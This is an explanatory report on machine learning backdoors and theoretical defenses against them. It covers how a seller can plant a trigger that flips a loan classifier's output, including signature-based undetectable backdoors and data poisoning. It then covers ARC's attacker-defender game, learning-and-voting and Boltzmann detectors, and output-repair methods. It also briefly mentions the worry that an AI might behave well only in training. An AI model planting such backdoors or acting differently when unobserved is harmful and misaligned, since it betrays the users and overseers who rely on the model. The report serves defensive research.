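# Mechanistic defenses against backdoors: detecting a trigger from how a model computes its output

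## Backdoors, triggers and two ways to look for them

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that alters the model's output on certain secret inputs, called triggers, and almost nowhere else. Anyone who knows a trigger can make the model misbehave at will, while the owner, who tests it on ordinary inputs, sees nothing wrong. A mechanistic defense tries to recognize a trigger from how the model computed its output on that one input, without running the model on others. The term "mechanistic defense" comes from *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical computer science paper from the Alignment Research Center (ARC).

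Suppose a bank buys a program to decide on loans. Each application consists of 64 yes/no features: whether the applicant's income exceeds a set level, whether the applicant has ever defaulted, and 62 others. The original function f approves applicants who have the income and have never defaulted, and denies everyone else. The seller instead delivers a backdoored function f*, which follows the same rule except that it also approves one secret combination of all 64 answers, the trigger x*, in which the income is too low. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which a fictional company called Snoogle trains a bank's loan classifier and then sells customers a "profile-cleaning" service that gets them approved by changing a few bits of the application, such as the last bits of the requested amount.

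Random testing will not find the exception. There are 2⁶⁴ possible applications, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so a tester who picks one uniformly at random hits the trigger with probability p = 2⁻⁶⁴. Let E be the expected number of tests up to the first hit. The first test misses with probability 1 − p, and the tester then expects to need E more. So E = 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E = 1/p, or one over the trigger's share of the inputs. At a million tests a second, this would take about 585,000 years on average. Even a trigger with a share of one in a million takes a million tests on average, and a tester who makes exactly that many still has a 37% chance of missing it. If the bank did stumble on x*, it would see one more approval, and because it has no copy of f to compare against, it would need some other reason to think the approval wrong.

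Some combinations of answers are more common than others among real applicants, so "share of the inputs" has to mean probability under the distribution D from which ordinary inputs come. For example, under the uniform distribution, each of the four combinations of the features "owns a home" and "rents a home" has probability 1/4, but few actual applicants answer yes to both. The attacker's constraint also depends on D. For a small number ε, the disagreement rate, the backdoored function must satisfy Pr[f*(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε when x is drawn from D, but also f*(x*) ≠ f(x*). In the loan example, with D uniform, ε can be as small as 2⁻⁶⁴.

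### Static and runtime detection

The bank could check the program for a backdoor before using it. This is static detection, in which the defender has a model but no suspect input. Or the bank could wait until an application arrives and check whether that application is a trigger for the program, which is runtime detection. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defenses, similarly separates offline from online defenses, though its offline group also includes checks on the training data.

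In theory, the prospects for static detection are poor. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to add a backdoor to any classifier using a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* (2023) explains that an added module checks each input for a valid signature and overrides the normal output if it finds one. The key holder can turn any input into a trigger with a slight edit. Anyone else would have to forge a signature, so carefully chosen test inputs are no more likely to reveal the backdoor than random ones. The module is still visible to someone who inspects the model's internals. But for certain networks with a single hidden layer, Goldwasser and colleagues also hid the backdoor in the random numbers used to start training. No efficient detector can then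 distinguish the model from a clean one, even with access to every weight and all the training data, provided that a standard cryptographic problem is as hard as cryptographers believe.

Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, also reached a pessimistic result, but without cryptographic assumptions. He studied networks of rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero, and triggers that work across a whole range of inputs. Detecting such a trigger means deciding whether there is a pattern that makes the network give the attacker's output for every input in the range. Wurm proved that this two-layered problem is complete for the complexity class Σ₂ᵖ, one level above the already hard problem of certifying that small disturbances cannot change a network's answer. His result concerns the worst case, and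 many individual networks may be easy to check.

Practical work is not much further along. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* tried to reconstruct unknown triggers from the internals of language models, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), the security community has not yet agreed on a practical and scalable defense for language models.

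Runtime detection spares the defender from searching for a trigger, because an attacker must submit one to use the backdoor. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, a short talk on ARC's work, compares the trigger to a secret password for a language model and notes that earlier work usually studied static detection, whereas ARC also gives the defender an input. However, the check must run every time the model is used, with little compute and few false alarms, and it can catch the backdoor only after the model is deployed. Christiano and colleagues consider detection at this stage good enough when the attacker has only one chance to modify the model, and ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* applies the same reasoning to the worry that an AI system might behave well only in training.

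### Trees, formulas and circuits

Whether a defense can work depends on the model class, which is the set of functions, together with their written descriptions, that both f and f* must come from. Three model classes recur in this subject.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests. Each internal node tests one feature, the input goes left or right depending on the answer, and the leaf at the end of the path holds the output. The honest loan rule is a tree with three leaves. The root tests income. A "no" leads to a leaf marked "deny", and a "yes" leads to a test for past default, which ends in "deny" or "approve". When the features are independent coin flips and no path repeats a test, an input reaches a given leaf at depth k with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so these leaves receive 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 of all applications.

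To plant the backdoor, the seller replaces the first "deny" leaf with a chain of 63 tests, one for each remaining feature. Any mismatch with the secret combination leads to "deny", and a full match leads to "approve". The new tree is still tiny, with 66 leaves, but the path to the secret approval is 64 tests long.

A Boolean formula computes its output by combining the features with AND, OR and NOT. If x₁ stands for sufficient income and x₂ for a past default, the rule without the backdoor is x₁ AND NOT x₂. The backdoored version adds an OR and a conjunction of 64 terms that is true only for the secret combination.

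A Boolean circuit uses the same operations as gates joined by wires, and one gate's output may feed several others. Suppose the output should be 1 when an odd number of the three features x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1. Let p be 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is 1. The output is then (p AND NOT x₃) OR (NOT p AND x₃). A formula in this form has to write out p twice, while a circuit computes p once and wires it to both places. Each further feature added this way roughly doubles the length of the formula but adds only a few gates to the circuit. ARC describes Boolean circuits as essentially as expressive as neural networks, which is why theorems about circuits matter to people who study neural networks.

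Of the three, trees make it easiest to see how an output came about, because each input follows one path and the rest of the tree plays no part. In a formula or a circuit, every gate computes something on every input, so no single path stands out.

### Learning a function from examples

Much of the theory compares backdoor defense with PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning. In PAC learning, the learner receives random inputs from the distribution D, together with the outputs of an unknown function f from a known class. It must return a hypothesis h that disagrees with f on at most a small share of inputs, and it must do so with high probability for every D and every f in the class. The learner is efficient if its running time is polynomial in the input size and in the inverses of the error and the failure probability.

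A lender approves every applicant whose income is above a hidden cutoff. A learner can guess that the cutoff is the lowest income it has seen approved. This guess is wrong only for applicants whose income lies between the true cutoff and the guessed one. The error rate can exceed 1% only if none of the examples came from the 1% of applicants just above the true cutoff. With 300 examples, the chance of this is 0.99³⁰⁰, a little under 5%, so 300 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

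The number of examples needed depends on how flexible the class is. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. Cutoff rules have VC dimension 1. A suitable cutoff can approve or deny any single income, but given incomes of 30,000 and 50,000, no cutoff approves only the lower one. A large class can also have a low VC dimension. There are 2⁶⁴ functions that approve exactly one of the 2⁶⁴ loan applications, but the VC dimension of this class is also 1, since none of them approves two applications at once. The class of all functions on 64 features has VC dimension 2⁶⁴. For neural networks, the VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to ARC. In the worst case, the number of examples needed grows roughly as the VC dimension divided by the permitted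 error.

PAC learning allows a small error rate, and a backdoor can change a program's outputs rarely enough to stay within it. If someone trains a new model on 300 random applications labeled by the backdoored program, the sample will almost certainly not contain the trigger, so the new model will tend to follow the rule the program uses when the trigger is absent.

Learning also limits attackers who rely on poisoning, a common method in which the attacker corrupts part of the training data and the model is then trained as usual. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, observed that if the rule for recognizing triggers enters the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, then the training procedure has learned that rule. A defender with as many labeled examples as the attacker used, including examples with triggers, can rerun the procedure and recover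 the rule. The defender still has to obtain those examples, and the argument does not apply to an attacker who chooses the function directly, as ARC allows.

### Black-box and mechanistic defenses

A black-box defense uses only the model's outputs on the inputs the defender runs. A mechanistic defense uses the structure of the model's computation on the given input. In the security literature, "black-box" usually describes the defender's access to the model. For Abad and colleagues, a black-box defender can submit inputs and observe outputs, while a white-box defender can also see the architecture, weights and training data. In this report, both "black-box" and "mechanistic" describe the method, so a defense that uses only the model's outputs is black-box even if the defender has all the weights.

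One of ARC's own defenses gives the defender the program's complete description but doesn't depend on what is inside the program. The defender uses the program to label random inputs, trains new models on those labels and takes a majority vote of their outputs on the suspect application. If the vote is "deny" and the program's output is "approve", the defender raises the alarm. A runtime defense from Goldwasser and colleagues doesn't depend on the model's internals either. It adds random noise to the suspect input many times and combines the model's answers.

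A mechanistic defender follows the suspect application through the program and doesn't need a second application. If the program is a decision tree, the defender traces the path that the application takes, and Christiano and colleagues' check measures how deep that path goes.

A program can be rewritten without changing any of its outputs. For example, x₁ AND NOT x₂ gives the same result as (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND x₃) OR (x₁ AND NOT x₂ AND NOT x₃). A black-box defense cannot distinguish these formulas, but a mechanistic defense may treat them differently. The mechanistic defender therefore has more information to use, but the attacker can exploit the same difference by choosing how to write f*.

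The term "mechanistic" is loosely defined. Christiano and colleagues introduced it using their tree check as an example, applying it to any defense that exploits a function's structure "in this kind of way". ARC conceded in a later post on its research program that it uses the word without a clear definition. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* comes close to a definition by contrasting algorithms that exploit underlying structure with those that reason inductively from samples.

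Christiano and colleagues first posted their paper on 4 September 2024, and it appeared in the proceedings of the conference Innovations in Theoretical Computer Science (ITCS 2025). Decision trees were the only natural class for which they had a mechanistic defense. Their other example, which they called somewhat contrived, was a class of random functions in which each function's description explicitly includes one exceptional input, so the defender only has to compare the suspect input with it. They wrote that they were "lacking in examples of mechanistic defenses" and asked other researchers to look for more.

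## Setting the test that a defense must pass

A seller who knows how the bank checks applications will build the backdoor to get past that check. A defense that stops a few known attacks may therefore fail against a new one. Christiano and colleagues instead define success through a game between an attacker and a defender. The game uses a fixed model class F, whose functions take n yes/no features and output 0 or 1. The defender commits to an algorithm, called the detector, which the attacker knows from the start.

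### The rules

It helps to imagine a neutral referee who makes the random draws.

1. The attacker chooses a distribution D over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. The referee draws the trigger x* at random from D and shows it to the attacker.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It is valid if it disagrees with f on at most a share ε of the inputs under D, and also disagrees with f at x*.
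4. The referee tosses a fair coin. The detector receives either f with a fresh random input x from D, or f* with x*.
5. The detector outputs "accept" or "reject".

If the detector received f and x, it wins by accepting. If it received f* and x*, it wins by rejecting, or with either verdict if f* is not valid, so an attacker gains nothing by breaking the rules.

The detector receives the function's full description, the input, the function's output on that input, and the values of ε and δ. It can also request random examples from D, labeled by the function it was given. A detector given f* therefore never sees a label from f, although the two functions give the same label on all but a fraction ε of inputs.

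In the loan example, the seller might choose the three-leaf tree as f and the uniform distribution as D. If the referee draws an applicant with too little income, f denies the application and f* has to approve it. A quarter of all draws are applications that f approves, and for these the seller has to build an f* that denies one good applicant. In both cases the seller can build f* with a chain of tests, using at most 66 leaves. So if F consists of all trees with at most 66 leaves, the seller always has a valid f*, with a disagreement rate of 2⁻⁶⁴. With a looser size limit, a more careful seller would start from an f that already contains long chains, so that the size of the tree would not reveal the backdoor.

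ARC describes the attacker's freedom to choose f and D as a worst-case assumption. A detector that wins under these rules needs no prior knowledge of what the honest program does or which inputs are common. The rules also put no limit on the attacker's computing power. Restricting outputs to 0 and 1 is less limiting than it may seem, because one can read a model's output one bit at a time. For functions with numerical outputs, Christiano and colleagues suggest requiring that the average of (f*(x) − f(x))² be at most ε and that f* and f differ by at least 1 at the trigger.

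### How simple detectors score

Let a be the detector's false-alarm rate, the chance that it rejects f on an ordinary input. Let b be its miss rate, the chance, over the random trigger, that the attacker has a valid f* and the detector accepts it. Each case comes up half the time, so the detector wins with probability 1 − (a + b)/2.

Suppose the attacker has a valid f* for every trigger. A detector that always accepts has a = 0 and b = 1, one that always rejects has a = 1 and b = 0, and one that flips a coin has a = b = 1/2. All three win exactly half the time, and so does any detector that looks only at the input. Since x and x* are both random draws from D, a detector that rejects a share r of ordinary inputs also rejects a share r of triggers, so a = r, b = 1 − r and the score is again 1/2. Screening for odd-looking applications therefore does no better than chance in this game, and to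 do better a detector has to find some connection between the input and the function.

The scores change if the attacker sometimes has no valid move. Suppose one common combination of answers makes up 90% of applications, ten rare combinations make up 1% each, and ε is 1%. Suppose also that F is flexible enough to label these eleven combinations in every possible way. The attacker can change the decision on any one rare combination. But if the referee draws the common combination as the trigger, changing its decision would alter 90% of outputs, so no f* is valid.

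| Detector | Score if every trigger allows a valid f* | Score if 10% of triggers do |
|---|---|---|
| Always accept | 50% | 95% |
| Always reject | 50% | 50% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 72.5% |

A detector that always accepts scores 95% here without catching a single trigger, and no other detector can do better. The attacker can set f's decisions on the ten rare combinations by tossing coins. Changing one of these decisions leaves them looking just as random as before, so the detector can only guess on these combinations. Christiano and colleagues use this kind of attacker to prove a general limit on what detectors can achieve.

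They also give an example in which the attacker has no valid move. In a class of 2ⁿ random functions, any two functions almost certainly differ on about half of the inputs, so a defender that always accepts wins every time. They call this example unsatisfying because it makes detection trivial. A high score can therefore come from the attacker's lack of options rather than the detector's skill.

### Defendable and efficiently defendable

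A model class F is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some detector wins the game with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. More exactly, there must be one detector such that, for every D and every f in F,

E over x* of [ min over f* in F of Pr(the detector wins) ] ≥ 1 − δ.

The minimum is inside the average because the attacker chooses f* after seeing x*. The detector may use random numbers. The attacker knows the algorithm but not what these numbers will be.

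Under the scoring formula, a detector with confidence 1 − δ has a + b of at most 2δ. With δ = 1%, a detector that never misses a trigger could still reject 2% of ordinary inputs, or 2,000 false alarms a year for a bank with 100,000 applications. Half of the cases in the game are attacks, but a real bank would expect far fewer, so it would want a much smaller δ.

This definition allows the detector unlimited time. Efficient defendability limits the detector's time but not the attacker's. F is efficiently defendable if there is a polynomial p such that, for every δ > 0 and every positive ε < 1/p(n, 1/δ), some detector achieves confidence 1 − δ in time polynomial in n and 1/δ. Christiano and colleagues also require that the functions have descriptions of polynomial length.

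The limit on ε is necessary because a larger ε lets the attacker make even the best detector fail more often. In the example with ten rare combinations, each of weight ε, the best detector fails with probability 5ε, half of their total weight. This is 5% when ε is 1%. When ε is 10%, the ten combinations make up all the applications, and the detector can only guess. If the functions in a class can vary freely on n rare inputs, the attacker can force a failure probability of nε/2, so the defender cannot get below δ unless ε is below 2δ/n, regardless of computing time. A definition that required success for every ε would therefore exclude all but trivial classes. The general threshold depends on the VC dimension of the class.

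An inverse polynomial ε still allows the backdoors that are hardest to find by testing. A seller who changes the decision on one of 2ⁿ equally likely applications produces a disagreement rate of 2⁻ⁿ, which is below any given inverse polynomial for large enough n. A smaller ε makes the defender's task easier because it restricts the attacker, whereas in PAC learning a smaller permitted error makes the learner's task harder.

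### Why the trigger is random

According to ARC, the defender could in general do no better than chance if the attacker could choose the trigger. The attacker would find two functions that agree on almost all inputs and choose as the trigger an input on which they differ. Either function could then equally be called the original. For example, a program that approves one odd low-income application might be an honest program with a backdoor added. But the exception might also be part of the original policy, and the attacker might have created the backdoored version by deleting it.

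Drawing the trigger at random doesn't solve this if the attacker sees it before choosing f. Christiano and colleagues show this with indicator functions, a class of VC dimension 1 in which each function approves exactly one loan application. For example, suppose D is uniform over eight possible applications and the referee draws number 5 as the trigger.

The attacker, who has seen the trigger, chooses as f the function that approves only number 5. For f*, the attacker picks an application at random, say number 2, and takes the function that approves only that one. f and f* disagree only on numbers 2 and 5. At the trigger, f approves and f* denies, as the rules require. The attacker has removed the existing exception at x* and added an unrelated one elsewhere.

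Whether the referee hands over f or f*, the detector sees a function that approves one random application, together with an unrelated random application. For f*, these are numbers 2 and 5. In both cases, the chance that the function approves the accompanying application is 1/8. When the random pick for f* is the trigger, the attacker lets f approve some other application, which makes the two cases match exactly. With n features, the attacker can do this whenever ε is at least 2/2ⁿ, and then no detector wins more than half the time.

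Under the actual rules, the attacker has to choose f first. Suppose f approves only application 3, and the referee then draws number 5. Because f denies number 5, f* must approve it, and the only function in the class that does so is the one that approves number 5 and nothing else. A detector can therefore reject whenever the function approves the input it came with. This fails only if the random input, or the trigger, happens to be number 3. Each of these has probability 1/8, so the detector wins with probability 7/8, and with 64 features it wins with probability 1 − 2⁻⁶⁴. (For other distributions the detector first has to check, from its samples, whether the function approves a common application. If it does, the detector accepts, since a valid f* can't change the decision on a common application.)

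So swapping two moves reduces the defender's success on this class from near certain to chance. Christiano and colleagues call the order of moves the "key symmetry-breaking assumption". The attacker chooses f without knowing x* but builds f* around x*, so a detector can look for signs that the function handles x* differently from other inputs.

*On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) uses a random target in a similar way. The attacker replaces part of the training set to cause a mistake on one test input, which the attacker knows and the learner doesn't. In one of the paper's examples, a loan applicant tampers with a bank's training data to get his application approved. Even without tampering, a learner with limited data will be wrong on some inputs, so the paper requires only that the learner be right with high probability over a random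 test input.

A real seller may well choose the trigger, or sell approvals only to selected customers. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) makes the opposite choice to ARC's and lets the attacker pick the input but not the distribution. This matters because confidence 1 − δ is an average over triggers. With δ = 1%, a detector with no false alarms may miss the trigger for up to 2% of applications, weighted by how common they are. An attacker who knows the detector and can choose the trigger would choose one of those applications.

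### What winning does not establish

The detector accepts or rejects one function on one input, without assessing whether the model as a whole is safe. Because the attacker chooses the original function f, it may itself be biased, wrong or full of secret exceptions, and the detector must still accept it on ordinary inputs.

The same holds for backdoored functions. The game never pairs f* with an ordinary input, although a bank that bought f* would run it on ordinary inputs nearly all the time. But f* belongs to F, so an attacker could have chosen it as the original function in another round. A detector with confidence 1 − δ must therefore accept f* on at least a fraction 1 − 2δ of ordinary inputs. A detector that rejected every program containing a suspicious exception would lose the game.

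Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues define a guarantee for the whole model, which they call global mitigation. The defender turns the suspect model into a new one, which must be practically the same as a model from a clean source, whether or not the suspect model had a backdoor. Kaneko's defender recovers the trigger rule itself, because blocking known triggers fails against an attacker who can generate new ones, whereas ARC's detector can win without learning that rule.

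The game also lets the attacker modify the model only once. Christiano and colleagues compare runtime detection to letting the defender modify the model after the attacker has finished. A seller who also supplies updates could modify the model again, and by then the program in use may depend on a trigger the seller knows. This order of moves made the indicator functions impossible to defend.

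## Detecting a trigger by running the model

A defender can win this game without looking inside the program. The delivered program gives the same answer as the original function f on an ordinary input and the opposite answer on a trigger, so a defender who knew f's output on the suspect input could detect a trigger by comparing the two answers. The defender has no copy of f, but the delivered program agrees with f on all but a fraction ε of inputs, so the defender can use its outputs to predict what f would do. Christiano and colleagues used this idea to build a black-box detector. A mechanistic defense is worth having only if it is faster than this detector or catches something the detector misses.

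### Learning a substitute and voting

The detector has four steps.

1. Draw random inputs from D and label them by running the suspect program.
2. Learn a substitute from these labels and use it to predict the answer on the suspect input.
3. Repeat the first two steps with fresh random inputs, r times in all.
4. Reject if more than half of the r predictions differ from the program's own answer. Otherwise accept.

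For the second step, Christiano and colleagues use a prediction method that Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published in 1994. Given m − 1 examples labeled by a function from a class of VC dimension d, it predicts the label of a new random input with an error rate of at most d/m. The method uses a graph with one node for each way the class can label all m inputs, and an edge between any two nodes whose labelings differ on exactly one input. Each edge is given a direction in advance, and it is always possible to choose the directions so that at most d edges point away from any node. If the m − 1 known labels are consistent with both possible labels for the new input, two joined nodes remain, and the method predicts the label from the node that the edge points to. This prediction is wrong only if the edge points away from the true labeling, which happens for at most d of the m inputs. Each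 of the m inputs is equally likely to be the new one, which gives the d/m bound.

The attacker's exceptions limit how many examples the defender can use. If the suspect program is f*, any input on which f and f* disagree gets the wrong label and may spoil the substitute. A larger sample makes the learner more accurate, but it is also more likely to contain such an input. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, the figures are:

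| Inputs per substitute | Chance of at least one wrong label | Highest error rate if all labels are right |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 20,000 | 18% | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 500,000 | 99% | 0.02% |

Christiano and colleagues use about 1/(5ε) inputs, here 20,000, which keeps the chance of a wrong label to at most 1/5 for each substitute.

Voting then corrects for the spoiled samples. The detector draws the samples independently, so by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that at least a quarter are spoiled is at most exp(−r/200). Voting helps less with inputs that are hard to predict, because most substitutes may get the same input wrong, so the detector relies on such inputs being rare. With correct labels, the average share of wrong predictions is at most d/m, so by Markov's inequality the share exceeds one half with probability at most 2d/m. This step requires the trigger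 to be random.

A defender who trained only one substitute would have to compromise on the sample size, m. The failure probability would be at most about d/m + mε/2, and this bound is smallest when m is √(2d/ε). In the example, that is about 4,500 inputs, with a failure probability of up to 4.5%, three times the 1.5% with voting.

The method comes from Hanneke and colleagues, who designed it for a fixed training set in which an attacker has replaced a fraction η of the examples. The learner splits the set into blocks of about 1/(7η) examples, trains a classifier on each block and takes a vote. Each altered example can affect only one block. The blocks must be large enough to train good classifiers, but small enough that the attacker can't alter an example in most of them. The margin of the vote also shows how secure a prediction is. If 100 classifiers split 70 to 30, an attacker who replaces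 19 examples can't change the result. In ARC's game, the defender can run the program on new inputs, so they don't need to divide a fixed set.

### How the VC dimension sets the limit

Christiano and colleagues proved that the best confidence a detector with unlimited computing time can reach is the larger of 1/2 and 1 − Θ(dε), where Θ(dε) is a failure probability equal to dε up to a constant factor. So for large classes, reliable detection is possible exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d.

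The learning-and-voting detector achieves this confidence. Given f and an ordinary input, it fails with probability at most 2d/m. Given f* and the trigger, half the predictions can be wrong only if at least a quarter come from spoiled samples or at least a quarter are wrong despite correct labels. With enough votes, the chance that a quarter come from spoiled samples is as small as the defender wants. The chance that a quarter are wrong despite correct labels is at most 4d/m, again by Markov's inequality. The game presents f or f* with equal probability, so the overall failure probability is at most 3d/m, plus a term that vanishes as r grows. Since m is just above 1/(5ε), the detector wins with probability at least 1 − 15dε.

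With d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, 15dε is 0.015, so the confidence is at least 0.985. The detector flags at most 1% of ordinary inputs and misses at most about 2% of triggers. About 2,700 votes are enough for this guarantee, which means running the program on 54 million random inputs. f and f* may disagree on around 540 of these inputs, but the defender can't tell which ones.

A smaller ε allows larger samples but doesn't require them. In the loan example ε is 2⁻⁶⁴, so a sample of size 1/(5ε) would be impractically large. There are fewer than 2⁶⁰⁰ trees with at most 66 leaves on 64 features, so the VC dimension of this class is below 600. A single substitute learned from 60,000 random applications then has an error rate of at most 1%. The chance that any of those applications is labeled wrong is negligible, so the bank wouldn't need a vote.

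Christiano and colleagues use the coin-tossing attacker, who hides a change among rare inputs, to show that no detector can do much better. A class of VC dimension d allows d − 1 such inputs, each with probability ε, so the detector's confidence is at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2. For d = 100 and ε = 0.00001, this limit is 0.9995. The best possible detector therefore fails between 0.05% and 1.5% of the time, and the proof does not narrow this range further. Hanneke and colleagues also left the exact constant undetermined in the poisoning problem.

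The condition on ε is strict for neural networks, because their VC dimension is close to their number of parameters. With a billion parameters, ε would have to be below about 7 × 10⁻¹³ for the formula to guarantee 99% confidence. ARC argues that this may be less of an obstacle than it seems. If the training set grows in proportion to the number of parameters, a disagreement rate well above 1/d would produce many disagreements during training, and training would remove them. The formula is also pessimistic, because neural networks usually learn from far fewer examples than their VC dimension suggests, which also helps a detector that works by learning.

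### Detectors that run in polynomial time

The 1994 prediction method takes exponential time because it searches for a good way to direct the edges of a huge graph. If the class has an efficient PAC learner, the defender can use that instead. Christiano and colleagues therefore conclude that every efficiently PAC learnable class is efficiently defendable.

To reach confidence 1 − δ, the defender sets both the learner's error and its failure probability to δ/12. A prediction is then wrong with probability at most δ/6 when the labels are correct. This δ/6 replaces d/m in the failure bound, so prediction errors contribute at most δ/2. With just over 200 ln(1/δ) votes, or 922 for δ = 1%, spoiled samples also contribute less than δ/2. Each sample must be large enough for the learner but no larger than about 1/(5ε), which is possible if ε is below a suitable inverse polynomial.

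A defender can sometimes do more than an ordinary learner, because the defender has the program and can run it on chosen inputs. No known algorithm efficiently learns polynomial-size decision trees from uniformly random examples alone, but efficient algorithms exist for learners who can choose their inputs. Christiano and colleagues use this fact to show that such trees are efficiently defendable under the uniform distribution.

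The converse of the result is false, since some classes are easy to defend but hard to learn. One example is a class of 2ⁿ random functions. The defender wins by accepting every input, but with overwhelming probability no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class. Looking up the functions' values requires a random oracle, an idealized source of random answers that every program can consult. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions, which ordinary programs can compute, are another example.

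### Averaging over nearby functions

The defender can also avoid learning from samples. In what Christiano and colleagues call the Boltzmann strategy, the defender picks a random function h that is close to the suspect program f′, and rejects if h and f′ disagree on the suspect input. Write |h − f′| for the share of inputs, under D, on which the two functions differ. The defender starts from a prior distribution P over the class and draws h with probability proportional to

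P(h) · exp(−m |h − f′|).

The number m controls how tightly the draws cluster around f′. The paper compares this to squinting at f′, which blurs details at individual points but keeps the overall shape.

In the earlier example, each function approves exactly one of eight equally likely applications. Here f* approves only the trigger, number 5. Any two functions in the class differ on two of the eight applications, so ε is 1/4. With m = 1/ε = 4 and a uniform prior, f* has weight 1 and each of the other seven has weight e⁻¹, about 0.37, so the defender draws f* 28% of the time. Otherwise h denies number 5, and the detector rejects. With 2⁶⁴ applications instead of eight, the defender would almost never draw f*, so it would almost always catch the trigger.

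The strategy works in general because the draws hardly depend on whether the defender has f or f*. Replacing f with f* changes the distance to any h by at most ε, so each weight, and the sum of all weights, changes by a factor of at most exp(mε). No function therefore becomes more than exp(2mε) times as likely to be drawn. For m = 1/ε, this factor is e², about 7.4. If draws around f would give the wrong answer at the trigger 0.1% of the time, draws around f* give it at most 0.74% of the time, even though the attacker built f* with that trigger in mind. A larger m brings the draws closer to f but increases this factor.

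With a suitable prior, the failure probability is at most a constant times dε · log(1/(dε)). The extra logarithm is about 7 for d = 100 and ε = 0.00001. It appears because the weights fall off gradually and the draws never converge fully to f, much as if the defender had learned from examples with a constant rate of wrong labels. Christiano and colleagues also showed that this method of analysis can't remove the logarithm.

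The authors consider the Boltzmann strategy more promising for real backdoors, despite its weaker bound. It needs only a single draw, whereas the voting detector has to learn many substitutes, and an approximation needn't train anything from scratch. For a neural network, the defender could add Gaussian noise to the model's parameters. The authors think such approximations may be more mechanistic. The exact strategy is black-box because |h − f′| depends only on outputs. But two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to noise in their parameters, so the approximate version would use something about how the model computes. It would also give the attacker a reason to choose the parameters carefully, and the proof covers only the exact distribution.

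Both strategies assume that f and f* belong exactly to the model class. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) drops the corresponding assumption in the poisoning problem and studies the case where no function in the class fits the data perfectly. The attacker can then raise the learner's error above the best function's by about √(dη), up to logarithmic factors, compared with about dη when a perfect fit exists. For d = 100 and η = 0.00001, √(dη) is 0.032 and dη is 0.001. Like the Boltzmann strategy, the paper's learner draws a function at random, with a probability that falls exponentially with the function's training error. The randomness matters because Hanneke and colleagues had shown that an attacker can roughly double the error of any deterministic learner. If backdoor detection behaves the same way, a bank whose honest program only roughly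 fits the assumed class would need disagreements to be much rarer.

### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues correct the program's output without checking whether the input is a trigger. They compare this to hand washing, an analogy they borrow from the cryptographer Or Zamir. People wash their hands without first checking for germs, and washing clean hands does no harm.

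One example is a program that adds and subtracts modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. Suppose n is 100 and a user wants 37 + 45. Instead of asking for 37 + 45 directly, the user picks a random number, say 81, and has the program compute 37 + 81 = 18 and 45 − 81 = 64, and then 18 + 64 = 82. All three answers are right together more than half the time, so repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum with high probability.

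The same idea works for polynomials. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by Neekon Vafa, who co-developed the repair method, describes the version for arithmetic in a finite field. Suppose the correct answer is a polynomial of degree *k* in the features. The defender draws a random line through the suspect input and runs the model at *k* + 1 other points on the line. Each point, taken alone, is uniformly random, so a model that is wrong on at most 1/(3(*k* + 1)) of all inputs is right at all *k* + 1 points with probability at least 2/3. Along the line the polynomial has only one variable, so these *k* + 1 values determine its value at the suspect input. For a linear function, which needs only two points, if the model outputs *a* at one step from the suspect input and *b* at two steps, the corrected answer is 2*a* − *b*.

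With real numbers, the points must be placed more carefully. In a 100-dimensional ball, only a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the volume lies within half a radius of the center, but points spread evenly along a line from the center would fall there half the time. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues found a way to choose points that lie on one line through the suspect input and are each uniformly distributed over the region. For linear functions of n features, the number of model runs doesn't grow with n, whereas learning such a function from scratch takes examples at least in proportion to n. But the repair magnifies small errors, so correcting every output to within δ requires a model that is already accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs.

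Averaging the model's answers over small random changes to the input is a weaker defense than using its answers at points on a random line. An attacker can corrupt the model's answers for all inputs near a chosen one with little effect on overall accuracy. The points on a random line are spread over the whole input space, so corrupting the answers at most of them would make the model noticeably inaccurate.

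If a repair recovers f's exact output, the defender can also detect the trigger by comparing that output with the suspect model's. But Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues require only an output that a clean source could have produced. Clean sources may differ from f on some inputs, so a difference between the repaired output and the suspect model's does not prove that the model has a backdoor.

Unlike the voting detector, these repairs also depend on assumptions about the true labels and the distribution of inputs. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues cite an earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which implies that if the distribution can be arbitrary, black-box repair is in general no easier than learning from trusted examples. They therefore assume that inputs are uniformly distributed and that labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial or another function with suitable structure. The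 open questions Alam and Saalmann list include whether natural language has any comparable structure.

### Costs of relearning

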